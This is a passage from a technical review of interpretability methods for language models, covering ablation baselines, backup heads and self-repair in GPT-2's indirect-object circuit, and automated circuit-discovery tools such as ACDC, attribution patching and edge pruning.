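| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Output from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with the same mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

For both methods, the zero baseline gave the worst results and the mean baseline gave the best. The choice of baseline mattered much less than whether the name movers were still present. The ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still had only four of the eight backup heads in its top eight.

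This test is somewhat circular, because Wang's team had identified the backup heads by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this by building a second list from the intact model alone. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and could copy it, but contributed little directly. Three of them were also among the eight backup heads Wang's team had identified. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

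But the backups are also easy to find without removing any heads. Ranking heads by how much attention they pay from the end of the prompt to the correct name identified the backups with an AUC of 0.96. On this task, attention patterns, which Clark's team relied on in 2019, identify the backups better than single ablation does, if the researcher already knows which relation to look for.

The conditional score also doesn't distinguish a triggered backup from spare capacity. In the toy case above, head B's effect grows from 0 to 0.9 if removing A triggers B, and from 0.1 to 0.9 if B always writes the same thing. The evidence that the backups respond to a removal comes from Gong's freezing experiment.

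The results are weaker outside the IOI name movers. In 12 tests covering four types of head, the team compared each head's score with how much of the repair it did. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads together with heads the method picked did more damage than removing them with random heads. A gradient-based score computed on the intact model did slightly better on average.

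### Mechanism or artefact?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because some apparent repair may be a side effect of off-distribution activations. They suggest freezing the normalisation, patching single paths or avoiding zero ablation.

This explanation is not enough for the IOI backups. Rescaling the stream multiplies the logit difference by the same factor, so a 2% change would add only about 0.07 to a difference of 3.56. Gong and colleagues also repeated their experiment with the normalisation factors fixed at their intact values. The backups' effects still grew about 80% as much, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

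They also varied the strength of the ablation. Reducing the name movers' outputs by a quarter disturbs the model much less than zeroing them, but the backup heads responded even then.

| Reduction in name movers' outputs | Logit difference | Length of backups' outputs (intact = 1) | Length of random heads' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
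| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Removing a quarter of the name movers' direct contribution would by itself lower the logit difference by about 0.63, but it fell by only 0.08. The backup heads' outputs grew steadily from the smallest reduction onwards. If these heads were reacting to an unnatural state, one might expect little response until the disturbance became large.

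The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong's team took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40 for finding the backups, which is worse than chance, so general disruption of a similar size doesn't bring out the same heads. Wang's original result is another check because his team found the backups using means from three-name prompts, which preserve much of the constant output that zeros remove.

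This is good evidence that the response is real, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has heads whose purpose is to compensate when other heads fail. Rushing and Nanda propose a simpler possibility, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis and present as speculation. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token, and several heads can make the same refinement. The first head to detect that a name is needed adds it, along with a signal that it has been added. If that head is missing, the signal is absent, so a later head adds the name.

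*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent self-repair is opposition between components that is already present in the intact model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the heads that the researchers could test responded to ablation in the proportion this account predicts, and all seven acted as counterweights. On this view, ablation changes one side of a relationship that operates on every prompt, rather than switching anything on. This would also explain why the backups respond to even a small reduction in the name movers' outputs.

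## Head-importance scores and pruning in automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, choosing each patching experiment based on the previous one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, so researchers soon tried to automate the search. They reused two tools from the BERT period: the gradient score that Michel and colleagues had used to rank heads, and the learned gates that Voita's team had used to prune them.

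### Testing every connection with ACDC

Arthur Conmy, who had co-written the IOI study, and four colleagues introduced an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
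2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, taking each component's incoming edges in turn.
3. Replace the activation on that edge with the saved one, and run the model on the original prompt.
4. If this moves the output distribution away from the intact model's by less than a threshold *τ*, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

The edges that are left form the circuit. The team measured the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence,

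*D* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*))

where *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the intact and the reduced model give to the next token *t*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and *τ* is 0.0575, the value the team used for one IOI run. If removing the first edge shifts the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence rises by 0.011 and the edge goes. If they shift to 0.6 and 0.4, it rises by 0.226 and the edge stays.

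ACDC applies its threshold to each removal separately, so many small losses can add up. The order of testing can also matter, because ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost other edges. On an induction task, the results depended on the order in which ACDC visited the heads in a layer.

With *τ* at 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads for the IOI task in eight minutes. All nine were in Wang's circuit, but ACDC missed the circuit's other 17 heads, including the negative name movers. With *τ* lowered to about 0.004, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang's team had not listed.

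### Adapting two pruning methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Michel's gradient score and with subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) developed for BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. Cao's team wanted to know which grammatical information BERT acquires in pretraining. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier on BERT's activations, but the classifier may learn the task on its own. Cao's team instead put Hard Concrete gates, the kind Voita's team used, on BERT's weights. They trained the gates and an output layer but kept the weights fixed.

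The gated BERT scored 86.9 on identifying grammatical relations, compared with 76.7 for a classifier. The team then replaced the weights of BERT's layers with random ones, and both scores fell to about 54. This is good evidence that most of what the gates found was already in BERT. But choosing which weights to keep is a kind of learning, so a high score for a gated model doesn't prove that the full model performs the task in the same way.

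Both pruning methods replaced whatever they removed with zeros. Conmy's team gave each a counterfactual version. In subnetwork probing, they put the gates on activations instead of weights, so that a gate with value *m* passes on

*m* *a* + (1 − *m*) *a*′

where *a* is the original activation and *a*′ the counterfactual one. They also dropped the trained output layer and trained the gates to keep the KL divergence low. For the gradient score, they replaced the head output in Michel's formula with the difference between the original and counterfactual outputs.

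### How the baseline changed the ranking

The main comparison used three language tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. IOI used three-name prompts as the counterfactuals. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. In Docstring, a four-layer model without MLPs has to pick the right variable name while documenting a Python function.

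The team varied the threshold, the penalty on open gates or the number of components kept, depending on the method, and checked which edges of the hand-found circuit each method recovered and which other edges it wrongly included. They summarized the results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect agreement with the hand-found circuit. They assumed the worst possible performance between the settings they tested, so a score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than chance.

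| Task | Baseline | ACDC | Gradient score | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Counterfactual | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Docstring | Zero | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |
| Greater-Than | Counterfactual | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Greater-Than | Zero | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
| IOI | Counterfactual | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| IOI | Zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |

With counterfactual activations, ACDC came first and the 2019 gradient score came last on every task. With zeros, subnetwork probing fell from second place to last, and the gradient score came first on IOI. Anyone who had run only the IOI comparison with zeros would have concluded that the gradient score was much better than either alternative.

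The gradient score barely changed between its two versions, which is odd because they multiply the gradient by different vectors. Using KL divergence here also causes a problem. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) pointed out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been removed, so its gradient there is zero. Every component should then score zero, so it isn't clear what the gradient column measured.

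The ranking also depended on the outcome measure. When the team kept the counterfactual activations but scored IOI by logit difference instead of KL divergence, the order reversed, with the gradient score at 0.836, subnetwork probing at 0.707 and ACDC at 0.589.

ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 when it used counterfactual activations. Researchers had compiled these transformers from programs instead of training them, and almost all their activations are zero anyway, so zero is an ordinary value there. In the trained Docstring model, using zeros left a circuit with 177 edges and a logit difference of −2.9. At the same threshold, counterfactual activations left 98 edges and a logit difference of 0.32, close to the full model's 0.48.

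Conmy's team also borrowed Cao's idea of testing on a scrambled model. They shuffled the weights of an induction model so that it no longer showed the behaviour, then used each method to search for a circuit that did. When activations were replaced with zeros, the gradient score and subnetwork probing both partly succeeded, so they can find circuits that aren't there. Subnetwork probing also did this to some extent with counterfactual activations. The team concluded that zeros are misleading and "should generally not be used".

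All the AUCs are calculated on the assumption that the hand-found circuits are correct, but the Docstring circuit is a weak standard. The researchers who proposed it had no software for testing individual edges. When Conmy's team ran the circuit's 37 edges alone, the logit difference was −1.6, meaning that on average the wrong variable name got a higher logit than the right one. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges had a logit difference of 0.58.

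### From head importance to attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is too slow for large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt. Michel's score avoids these repeated runs because one backward pass scores every component.

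Turning it into an estimate of patching takes one change. Michel's mask *ξ* multiplies a head's output *a*, so setting it to 0 leaves zeros. Let it instead mix the output with its counterfactual value *a*′, as in the adapted gates:

*ξ* *a* + (1 − *ξ*) *a*′

The chain rule now gives a slope, at *ξ* = 1, of

∂*L*/∂*ξ* = (*a* − *a*′) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

Following this slope in a straight line to *ξ* = 0 estimates the effect of the patch:

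*L*(*a*′) − *L*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

This is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching. If *a*′ is zero, the absolute value of the estimate equals Michel's score. In the toy case from the first section, where *a* is 6, *a*′ is 4 and the logit difference rises by 1 per unit, the estimate is −2, which is the exact effect of the swap.

Conmy and colleagues note that their adapted version of Michel's score is the same as attribution patching, apart from the absolute value. Syed's team lists Michel's study among earlier methods for finding circuits automatically, while Kramár's team credits the straight-line approximation to Molchanov, whom Michel had also cited. Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value for each input before averaging, as Michel's team had, but they cite Syed for this step.

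To score edges instead of whole components, Syed and colleagues multiplied the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of the component that reads it. For an edge from *u* to *v*, with outputs *z<sub>u</sub>* and *z<sub>u</sub>*′, the score is

(*z<sub>u</sub>*′ − *z<sub>u</sub>*) · ∂*L*/∂(input of *v*)

Edge attribution patching scores all 32,000 edges using two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. Its results matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC's did on two of the three language tasks.

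The fast method succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the Docstring task, the estimated effects of edges explained only 27% of the variation in their measured effects, and Syed's team judged the estimates to be about twice as large as they should have been. For the edges with the most exaggerated scores, the outcome changed quickly at first as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, then levelled off. Running ACDC on the edges that the fast method kept improved the results further, so the team recommended using the two methods in sequence.

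A method can find many of the same edges that researchers picked, even if it measures the edges' effects poorly. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argued that overlap is the wrong test. They tested the faithfulness of circuits from GPT-2 small by replacing everything outside each circuit with counterfactual activations and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Their six tasks included IOI, subject-verb agreement and the "The nurse said that" prompts from Vig's team. Circuits from edge attribution patching could overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be less faithful than others with similar overlap.

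### Where the straight line fails

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the original activation. If the curve is flat there, the estimate is close to zero, even if the outcome would drop a long way as the activation changed further. The two heads in the second section both get a gradient score of 0 for this reason, because each writes 0.9 towards a sum capped at 1.

Hanna's team responded by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. They blended the token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, in *m* equal steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original one. They then used the average gradient in the edge formula. Five steps were enough in practice and took about five times as much computation.

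Suppose the two capped heads write 0 on the counterfactual prompt and their outputs grow in proportion to the blend. At the five steps, their sum is 0.36, 0.72, 1.08, 1.44 and 1.8. The slope is 1 at the first two steps, where the sum is below the cap of 1, and 0 at the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.4, and each head scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Removing only one head lowers the output by 0.1, but the score is higher because both heads change together along the path. In this example, the method gives both members of a redundant pair a substantial score, which single ablations can't do.

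Another version blends one component's activation at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It would give either capped head a score of about 0.1, the effect of removing that head alone. The two versions measure different things whenever heads can substitute for each other. Blending inputs also has a drawback. An embedding halfway between "John" and "Sally" matches no token the model has ever processed, so the gradients there are computed from off-distribution activations.

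On the six tasks, circuits found with integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those found with the single slope. Circuits found by measuring every patch were sometimes more faithful than either, although that method, like the other two, scores each edge separately. Averaging the slope over blends also solves the problem with KL divergence, because the gradient of KL divergence is zero only at the original prompt.

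Kramár and colleagues traced many of the missed components to the flat region that Elhage's team had described, in which a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose the attention weight is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) and a patch moves *s* from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.99, but the slope at *s* = 5 is only 0.0066, so the straight-line estimate for a change of −10 in *s* is −0.07.

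The fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on prompts about cities, it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect and its effects through later layers nearly cancel, as they do in self-repair. When Gong's team zeroed the name movers, self-repair made up for 2.24 of the 2.52 lost directly. An estimate that got the direct loss right but overstated the repair by 10% would put the net loss at 0.06 instead of 0.28.

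Kramár's team reduced this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing the scores and averaging their absolute values. Blocking a compensating layer reveals the effect it was masking. The method needs a backward pass for every layer. Of the three worst misses it corrected among MLP components, two had direct effects more than five times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation.

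They recommend treating the estimates as a shortlist. The experimenter actually patches the top-scoring components to remove false alarms, then patches random groups of the others to limit how much the estimates could have missed. More recently, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed a second-order correction that accounts for curvature, as Optimal Brain Damage did for pruning.

### Learning which edges to keep

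Gates avoid straight-line estimates, because training measures the loss with components partly or wholly removed. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues put gates on individual edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). They kept the model's weights frozen and filled each removed edge with its counterfactual activation, so that component *v* receives

Σ<sub>u</sub> [*m<sub>uv</sub>* *z<sub>u</sub>* + (1 − *m<sub>uv</sub>*) *z<sub>u</sub>*′]

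from the components *u* before it. Training adjusts only the gates *m<sub>uv</sub>*.

Patching in activations from a counterfactual prompt, with the model's weights fixed, changes both choices that made Voita's pruning results hard to apply to the original model. The remaining heads can't take on new functions because their weights don't change. Later layers also still receive the constants that a removed head normally supplies, provided the head supplies them on the counterfactual prompt too.

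Learning the gates together also lets the method account for interactions between edges, which a separate score for each edge can't do. But redundancy remains a problem, because a penalty on open gates still favours closing one of two interchangeable edges. Conmy's team had tested a toy model in which either of two heads was enough. ACDC and subnetwork probing both found only one of the heads, and the gradient score found neither.

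Edge Pruning found sparse and faithful circuits, and the team used 32 H100 GPUs to scale it up to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching is faster on small datasets, and the team suggested running that method first to narrow down the edges. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which is a lot to interpret by hand. The team also warned that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

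### Which methods lead

Until 2025, most teams chose their own tasks and measures for testing their methods. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) provides shared tasks, a private test set and a public leaderboard. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This follows Hanna's advice to test faithfulness, and it doesn't require a hand-found circuit. Because the measure covers a range of sizes, a method can't win by doing well at only one.

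*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches did particularly well in a competition that used the benchmark. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Both results suggest that the individual scores are noisy, and that reducing the noise may be easier than finding a better formula.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer method called RelP had the best results on the benchmark among attribution methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues are not neutral, since they had developed the same method at the same time as the team that named it. RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it simplifies the model for the backward pass by treating attention patterns, normalisation factors and the gating inside MLPs as constants,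 and by splitting the gradient in half wherever the model multiplies two activations.

The halving comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita's team had used in 2019 to rank heads before pruning them, so RelP combines two of the older scores. Because RelP holds attention patterns constant, a head's score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. The study doesn't measure how much this omission matters. Olsson's pattern-preserving ablation left out the same effect.

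Arora's team tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked MLP neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, then kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the others with their means. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten and did worse in almost every setting.

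Most text has no natural counterfactual, so Arora and colleagues also tried ranking neurons without one. They set the counterfactual value in the formula to zero, which reduces it to the activation times its gradient. This is Michel's score, apart from the absolute value and the simplified backward pass. In the main tests of the resulting circuits, however, they replaced the removed neurons' activations with their means. They moved the tests with zeros to an appendix because zeros may push activations off-distribution.

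## Experiments that change only the baseline

Zeros may push activations off-distribution, which is a reason for caution, but that doesn't establish how much a result depends on the replacement value. Since 2023, several teams have measured that dependence by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the replacement value.

### Random noise or a contrasting prompt

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completes factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". To make the model fail, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored activations from the run without noise and looked for where this brought back the right answer. The largest effects came from MLPs in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

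Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, whereas a contrasting prompt needs a comparable subject with the same number of tokens. But the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. The usual level is three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model can still recover the right answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with both kinds of corruption. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts ("The Eiffel Tower is in" could be paired with "The Colosseum is in") and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with contrasting prompts. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five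 times as high with noise as with contrasting prompts.

With noise, restoring several layers together also produced a sharper peak, 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the noise results were illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, contrasting prompts gave the sharper peak. But the choice of corruption clearly affects how strongly the evidence points to one part of the network.

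The IOI task allows a better check because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads involved. Zhang and Nanda either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to it, then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers by changing the name, but only two S-inhibition heads and no name movers by adding noise.

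Head 0-10, a duplicate-token head, helps performance in Wang's circuit, but noise also gave it a negative effect, as if the head hurt performance. Because the head is in the first layer, it reads the noisy embedding directly, and it lost most of its usual attention to the first "John".

The name movers provide further evidence. In clean runs, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. On the contrasting prompts they behaved the same way, with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. This split might be normal behavior when the model can't identify the repeated name, so it doesn't prove that the noise broke anything. But that wouldn't easily explain why restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference on the contrasting prompts (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) and only about half of it with noise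 (0.49). The noise must have been reaching the name movers by a route other than those heads. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and recommend contrasting prompts wherever possible.

Models may even be able to detect this kind of interference. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbs the attention and MLP outputs in every layer for each token of a sentence, then asks the model a question with two possible answers. If a model can report the disturbance, later layers have access to a signal that ordinary text might never produce. However, that signal need not affect the behaviour under study, and Meng's team added noise only to the embeddings, not to every layer.

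The comparison between noise and contrasting prompts also depends on how the outcome is measured. On the contrasting prompts, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03. As a result, the experiment missed negative name mover 11-10 when it measured probability. With noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which left more room for a decrease, and the experiment detected both negative heads. This advantage is unrelated to how natural the noise is. When the outcome was the logit difference, the experiment detected both heads with either kind of corruption.

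The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed "Mary" and the first "John" but not the second, all three name movers showed up in almost every version of the method. This corruption tests where the model handles the names themselves, while changing only the second "John" tests how it works out which name to avoid.

### Re-testing published circuits

Zhang and Nanda compared ways of finding components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how the score of a finished circuit depends on the test, and lists six choices that every such test involves.

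| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| What to replace | A part's whole output, one connection, or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or follow the ones that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Break a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
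| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023, including those by Vig's, Wang's and Conmy's teams, and no two made all six choices the same way.

Wang's team had obtained the IOI circuit's score of 87% by replacing the whole outputs of heads with means over three-name prompts, keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. Miller and colleagues varied three of these choices:

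- Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores.
- Using the value from one three-name prompt instead of a mean gave lower scores. The difference was highly significant for whole outputs (*p* = 0.00001) but not for connections.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies also gave lower scores.

Wang's hypothesis is about particular connections at particular positions, so the version of the experiment that tests both fits it best. The median score in that version was well over 100%, so the circuit alone scores the right name further above the wrong one than GPT-2 does. Some other versions gave scores below 0%.

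If everything after the replaced components were linear, replacing their outputs with means or with values from single prompts would give the same average logit difference, so the gap comes from how later layers respond to the particular values. The score also rose steadily as Miller's team included more prompts in the mean. Wang's team had used about seven per template.

The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller's team got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

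The score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values are probably not very informative about the circuit, because the percentage becomes very large whenever the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The wide middle range is more worrying, because a circuit that recovers 60% on some prompts and 120% on others can average close to 90% without describing the model well on either group. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

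Miller's team found similar problems in two other circuits. In Docstring, the task of naming variables in Python documentation, replacing connections with mean activations gave much better scores than replacing them with activations from a single prompt. Limiting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered the scores, the opposite of the IOI result, so the heads probably mattered at positions that the original researchers had left out.

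The other circuit comes from the language model Pythia-2.8B. The model has to say whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When every component's activation was replaced with its mean, the model did about as well as guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these replacements, but much higher with means. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, since they wanted to find where the model looks up the sport, not every component involved.

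### The least damaging constant

If different baselines do different amounts of damage, one response is to search for the value that does the least. Li and Janson call this *optimal ablation*. They start from the question of how well the model could have done without the component. To answer it, they hold the rest of the model fixed and require a replacement that carries no information about the particular prompt. Among all such replacements, they choose the constant

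*a*<sup>∗</sup> = argmin<sub>a</sub> E<sub>x</sub> *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

*M*(*x*) is the intact model's output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output when the component's value is *a*, and *L* measures how far apart these two outputs are. The average is over all prompts in the task.

As a toy case, suppose a component writes 4, 5 or 6 equally often, the model outputs whatever the component writes, and *L* is the squared difference.

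| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | (16 + 25 + 36)/3 = 25.67 |
| Value from a random prompt | 1.33 |
| Mean (5) | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |
| Best constant (5) | 0.67 |

The random replacement is 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. Used as constants, those values would give losses of 1.67, 0.67 and 1.67, so the random replacement's expected loss is their average, 1.33. Li and Janson's proof generalizes this step. Any replacement that ignores the prompt is equivalent to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from those constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

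In the toy case, the mean is already the best constant. If later layers cap the output at 5, however, the intact model outputs 4, 5 or 5. The mean still gives 5, with a loss of 0.33, but a constant of 4.67 lowers the loss to 0.22. Real models have many such non-linear steps, and no formula gives the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They measured how ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small affected performance on the IOI task. The last column of the table shows the damage done by the best constant as a share of the damage done by that row's method, for the median component.

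| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual method | Best constant's damage as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Another IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matching three-name prompt (counterfactual) | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, replacing its values with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing them with the best constant. Using means did about three times as much damage as the best constant, and using values from random IOI prompts did nearly six times as much. In the toy case, too, random values did twice as much damage as the mean.

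Zeros, means, random values and the best constant all remove the same information about which prompt the model is reading. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond what the best constant causes to spoofing, the insertion of wrong information. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the effect that the older methods measure for a typical component. A large effect under zero ablation would then be poor evidence that a component matters. Zero ablation would also be unreliable for comparing components, since its ranking agreed least with the counterfactual one.

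The agreement with counterfactual prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either method is correct. Li and Janson think counterfactual values cause some spoofing, because the best constants did much less damage than counterfactual values did for whole circuits.

The method also has limits. It chooses the constant that works best on the task's prompts, so the constant can preserve information those prompts have in common. On IOI prompts, it could still indicate that one of the names is repeated, which is the information Wang's team used three-name prompts to remove. The constant also doesn't have to be a value the component ever writes, so it could make later layers compute in ways they normally don't. That may not matter to a researcher who wants to know how well the model could do without the component.

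When an experimenter removes many components, each needs its own constant. The fitted constants can then compensate for one another, somewhat as the surviving heads do in a retrained model. Unlike those heads, constants can't carry information about the current prompt. Li and Janson report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the constants to make the loss low. The method is also impractical in a search like ACDC, which would need new constants for every circuit it considered.

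### Results that change and results that hold

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small effect can depend on the baseline. The team asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words, and gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, so some prompts use only rare words and others only common ones. For the contrasting prompt, the team replaced the repeated words with random ones from the same band.

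The team used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for four bands and a mixed control condition, with three datasets for each. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. To test whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections shared by all conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured accuracy on every band.

The added connections helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own. When the baseline was contrasting prompts, they helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on their own band, a small but statistically significant difference. When the baseline was zeros, the difference was at most 1.2 points, and the team concluded that it had disappeared.

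The advantage may have come from the replacement values. ACDC keeps a connection if the values from the contrasting prompts would do damage there, and those values come from words in the band under study. Connections found with rare words may therefore be the ones where activations from other rare words are most disruptive. Zeros are the same for every band, so using them would remove this advantage. But finding no advantage with zeros is weak evidence, because the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

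The broader conclusion, that circuits with different connections can perform the same task, doesn't depend on this comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, using six-token prompts with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the choice of "is" or "are". Again, the circuits differed between bands, but each worked on the other bands, and the connections that most bands shared recovered nearly all the accuracy.

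Another of Miller's six choices had a much larger effect on the copying task. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, testing single connections had raised the score, so the stricter test doesn't always give a lower score.

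Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew their main conclusions from zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. To test whether circuits are specific to a task, they scored the components of five models on 1,000 examples for each of six tasks. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on its own task and on the other five.

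With scores from integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP scores, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example belonged to the task's circuit.

Zeroing alone could easily have produced the first result. The circuits found with integrated gradients consisted largely of MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the components in two Gemma models. If later layers rely on constants from those MLPs, zeroing the MLPs would damage every task, even if they also did something specific to one. Li and Subramani found that their conclusions still held with mean ablation, which leaves the constants in place, so the lack of specificity is unlikely to be just a side effect of zeroing.

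The advantage in the copying task was only a few percentage points, so a modest change in the test could hide it. Li and Subramani's main claim is about a broad pattern across tasks and models, which can still hold when the baseline changes, even if the individual effects change considerably.

### Does each baseline answer a different question?

Miller and colleagues think "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", and they do not name a best baseline. Zeros are suitable for finding everything GPT-2 needs for IOI, including whatever makes it predict that a name comes next. Means over three-name prompts are suitable when the aim is to find how GPT-2 chooses between the names, given that it will produce one.

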